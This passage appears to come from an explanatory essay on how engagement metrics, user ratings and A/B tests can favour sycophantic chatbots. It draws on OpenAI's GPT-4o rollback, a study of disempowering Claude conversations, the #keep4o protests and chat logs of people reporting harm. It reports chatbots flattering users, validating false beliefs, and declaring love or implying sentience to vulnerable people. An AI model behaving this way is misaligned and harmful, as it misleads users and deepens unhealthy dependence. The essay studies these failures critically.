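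OpenAI didn't say in its account which usage figures mattered. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. It reports that the rate at which people came back each day or week had become an important measure by that April. Engineers made many candidate versions, and a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety went into the A/B test. Four employees said that users preferred the replies of a version called HH and were more likely to return to it daily.

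The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, but three employees say the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss it. If the employees are right, the company knew what worried the testers and still gave more weight to the test.

HH is good evidence that a usage test can favour a sycophantic version, as the argument about retention predicts. But HH did better on both ratings and daily return, so it isn't clear that OpenAI would have chosen differently without the retention figures. The flattery also came from training on ratings, and the A/B test didn't screen it out. Neither account gives the length of the test or the size of the gain, or offers evidence that HH changed what its users wanted. They may have returned more often because they enjoyed the praise, or because HH was better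 at other things.

### What the rollback restored

OpenAI began the release on Thursday, April 24, and completed it the next day. Users soon complained about ChatGPT's absurd praise. When one mockingly proposed a café serving soggy cereal, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night, and on Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

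People therefore overruled the test only after launch, because of complaints and the company's own monitoring. Neither account reports that usage fell. The complaints may have come from a minority whose irritation was hidden by the test's averages. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) found both reactions in Reddit discussions from the second half of 2025. Many users found the flattery annoying or worried that it would validate bad decisions. Others, often people dealing with trauma, mental illness or isolation, sought out affirming replies. A version can score higher on average by pleasing the second group more than it annoys the first.

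Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the rollback restored GG, a version from late March that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had implied was also too sycophantic. GG was better than earlier versions at mathematics, science and coding, and the company didn't want to lose those gains. Its flattery thus survived alongside useful traits, as Price's equation allows when a company keeps a version for other reasons.

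OpenAI first explained GPT-4o's sycophancy by saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). A longer test would detect flattery that users soon tire of, but it would also reward any attachment that kept them coming back, as with recommender feeds.

In its longer account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch process, give hands-on testing more weight and let some users try new models early. It also promised to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when the A/B results look good. This gives testers a veto they lacked in April, but only over problems that someone notices, and a gradual rise in reliance is harder to notice in a short session than excessive praise. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance, but at the time of the update that research wasn't part of the launch process.

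OpenAI still sought more usage after GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back more against delusional thinking, became the default in August 2025. In October, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, according to four employees. His message linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's spokesperson said that the company watches whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful. Return visits may be a sign of usefulness, but HH also brought people back.

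### What Claude's users rated highly

OpenAI partly blamed users' ratings for the flattery. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) found separate evidence that ratings can favour conversations that may harm people. They looked for conversations that could lead someone to hold false beliefs, adopt moral judgements that aren't their own or act against their values. They call this risk "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows whether the harm occurred.

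The researchers had language models screen and classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to give the user false beliefs, and the other severe forms were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software. Claude most often risked giving people false beliefs by validating what they already thought, and less often by fabricating information.

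Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, in each of its three forms, got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had visibly adopted a false belief. But ratings were well below average when there were signs that users had actually acted against their values. Those signs often included regret, for instance from people who had sent a message Claude wrote for them and then felt it didn't sound like them.

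The timing of a rating could change which behaviour training reinforces. A user might love a chatbot's draft of a message to an ex-partner but rate it much lower after sending it. Training on the earlier rating would then reinforce a reply the user came to regret.

The ratings are limited evidence. Each one covers a whole conversation, so the user may have liked some other part of it. There is also no record of how the same person would have rated a different reply, and people who rate conversations may not be typical users. But the pattern held across topics, so more generous ratings for relationship advice than for code can't fully explain it.

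A reward model can be less biased than the ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the reward model to pick the best of N, where a larger N means stronger selection. If 30% of replies were disempowering, a reward model that always scored them highest would raise their share of the picks to 51% at N = 2 and 94% at N = 8. One whose scores were unrelated to disempowerment would leave the share at 30%.

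The real reward model barely pushed Claude towards or away from disempowering replies, whereas the raw ratings might have pushed it towards them. This makes OpenAI's explanation more plausible, since adding raw ratings to a reward model like this one could be enough to favor such replies. The prompts were artificial, though, so the result may not hold for ordinary conversations.

In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, rising sharply around June 2025, shortly after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. New versions could have caused this by making people more inclined to defer to Claude and then ask it to decide more for them. But users may also have grown more comfortable confiding in a chatbot, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. The rise took several months instead of coming all at once with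 the new models, and Sharma and colleagues don't attribute it to any single cause. They studied separate conversations and didn't follow individuals, so they couldn't tell whether anyone's preferences had changed.

### When users wanted the old version back

When OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on August 6–7, 2025, it also removed GPT-4o for most users. Many of them protested online under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the nine days that followed. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion or something similar, and 13%, including some of the same posts, described practical dependence, such as a creative business built around the model.

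OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option for paying users. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* puts the reversal within 24 hours, too soon for retention data to reveal much. The company seems to have responded to complaints rather than to a measured loss of users. Attached users can therefore influence which version survives by complaining, even without an A/B test.

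The reprieve lasted about six months. When OpenAI (2026) announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, it wrote that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure probably understates how many people were attached to the model, since most users don't pay and so couldn't choose it. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that users protested again, partly because they found the newer model cold. This time OpenAI retired the model anyway.

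GPT-4o's influence on its successors may matter more than those six months, because a style can remain after the version that made it popular is retired if users ask for it and engineers build it into the next one. OpenAI wrote that feedback from people who preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which offered more control over warmth and enthusiasm. Individual versions don't last long; according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, GPT-5.1 left ChatGPT on March 11, less than a month after GPT-4o.

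The GPT-4o case is the closest public example from a mass-market chatbot of the full process, in which a version affects its users and their reaction then affects later versions. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) cites a researcher's warning that a model built for emotional attunement can lead its users to oppose its removal. The evidence is weakest on whether GPT-4o changed what people wanted. Some users may always have wanted a warm confidant and found one for the first time. Others had spent months learning how to get good work out of one model and didn't want to start again. In a trial by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a friendlier chatbot increased people's desire for AI companionship, which makes a real change in preferences plausible, but GPT-4o's users were not randomly assigned to it.

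People also objected to how OpenAI handled the change. Lai argues that losing the choice of model turned private complaints into a collective protest about users' rights. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) examined a larger collection of about 57,000 posts and found that about 15% concerned people's experiences with GPT-4o and a similar share concerned OpenAI's response and whether users could trust the company. A company that abruptly removed a popular spreadsheet program might face similar anger without having changed anyone's tastes.

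The posts are also a poor guide to how common attachment was. Lai's sample came from only 381 accounts, and people who didn't mind the change had little reason to use the hashtag. OpenAI estimated, from a sample of conversations after GPT-5's release, that 0.15% of users showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that would be 1.2 million people, enough to organize a loud protest but too few to have much effect on an average across all users.

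### How attachment can bias the next test

Attachment to an existing version can also affect an A/B test directly. Suppose versions X and Y are equally good, and 60% of new users of either one return the next day. Everyone in the test has been using X, and 10% have become attached to it. Of these, 80% return if they keep X and 50% return if the company moves them to Y. The overall rates are

X: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.80 = 62%

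Y: 0.9 × 0.60 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 59%

X wins by three percentage points because some users are already attached to it. Y would have the same advantage if it had come first. Random assignment doesn't remove this bias. It spreads people attached to X evenly across both groups, but only those who get Y lose X. The company could avoid the bias by testing on new users, as Chai did with its reward models, or reduce it by running the test until people had adjusted to Y.

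If attachment works this way, a company that replaced a very engaging chatbot with a safer one would lose some existing users even if new users liked both equally. Turley's complaint that GPT-5 wasn't connecting with users could partly reflect this. It could equally mean that people who had never used GPT-4o found GPT-5 less appealing.

### Long conversations in the logs of people who reported harm

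Attachment to a chatbot is sometimes part of a much more serious problem. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the logs of 19 people who, according to them or their families, had suffered psychological harm from using chatbots. Many came from a support group. GPT-4o was the model for 81% of the messages where the logs identified one. This doesn't show that GPT-4o is worse than other models, because it was ChatGPT's default for much of the period and the researchers had too little data to compare it with GPT-5.

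In the logs, some users seem to change what they want from a chatbot. One started by asking for career advice and ended up planning a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another fell in love with a character while writing a screenplay. Unlike ratings and A/B averages, a log can show these changes within one person over time. But it can't show what the same person would have come to want without the chatbot, or with a less affectionate one.

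Moore and colleagues had a language model label each message with any of 28 codes, such as whether it expressed romantic interest or whether the chatbot implied that it was sentient. For each code, they then fitted the regression

log(messages remaining) = β₀ + β₁ × (code present) + β₂ × (fraction of conversation completed) + error

The remaining conversation was more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, whether from the user or the chatbot, as after messages that did not. This ratio, e^β₁, was more than 1.5 for messages in which the chatbot claimed or implied sentience.

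The regression can't establish that declarations of love keep people talking, because it mainly tests whether romantic messages occur in longer conversations. Halfway through a conversation of 20 messages, 10 remain, and halfway through one of 200, 100 remain. For any two messages at the same fraction of their conversations, the ratio of the messages remaining equals the ratio of the total lengths. If chatbots become affectionate only after 100 messages, short conversations will contain no declarations of love, and β₁ will be positive even if the declarations don't persuade anyone to stay.

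The published regression doesn't control for who the user is, so people who enjoy romantic role-play and also write a lot could produce the whole effect. A more informative test would compare conversations by the same person at, say, the hundredth message, some with a romantic reply and some without, and see which continued longer. The user may also be the one who starts the romantic exchange. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot's odds of doing so within the next three messages were 7.4 times the baseline.

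The data are also uneven. The median conversation had 14 messages and the longest had 5,067, and the regression counts each message separately. Three of the 19 participants account for 57% of all messages. Moore and colleagues accounted for correlation between messages from the same person, but with so few people the margins of error are rough.

Mislabelling is less of a concern for these results. In a validation sample, human reviewers agreed with only 61% of the language model's labels overall, but they agreed with 11 of 12 labels for a chatbot's romantic interest and 13 of 14 for its claims of sentience.

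Everyone in the study had reported harm, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion. There is therefore no comparison group to show whether affectionate messages are more common among people who come to harm than among heavy users who don't. The logs do show that chatbots on the market told vulnerable people that the chatbot loved them or was conscious, often in very long conversations. A company that chose between versions by the number of messages sent would count those conversations as successes, regardless of why they were long.

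### What the lawsuits allege

By November 2025 OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Moore and colleagues cite seven suits that two legal groups filed against the company that month, alleging dependency, addiction, delusions and suicide. The allegations in these suits are not court findings. After the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued in August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could degrade in long conversations. That acknowledgment doesn't concern how the company chose between versions.

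The evidence about engagement targets comes mainly from employees who spoke to reporters. Turley confirmed in an interview that OpenAI had hired a company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Employees whom the newspaper doesn't name described HH's daily return rate and the 5% goal, though several of them agree.

OpenAI's internal records could show whether HH had a lasting effect on the people who used it longest, which the lawsuits and the reporting leave open. When the company withdrew HH, it moved the people who had tested it and everyone else to the same version. This accidentally created a post-period like the ones in Google's ad experiments, although everyone had also used HH for a few days after its launch. OpenAI could compare how often the test's two groups returned after the withdrawal.
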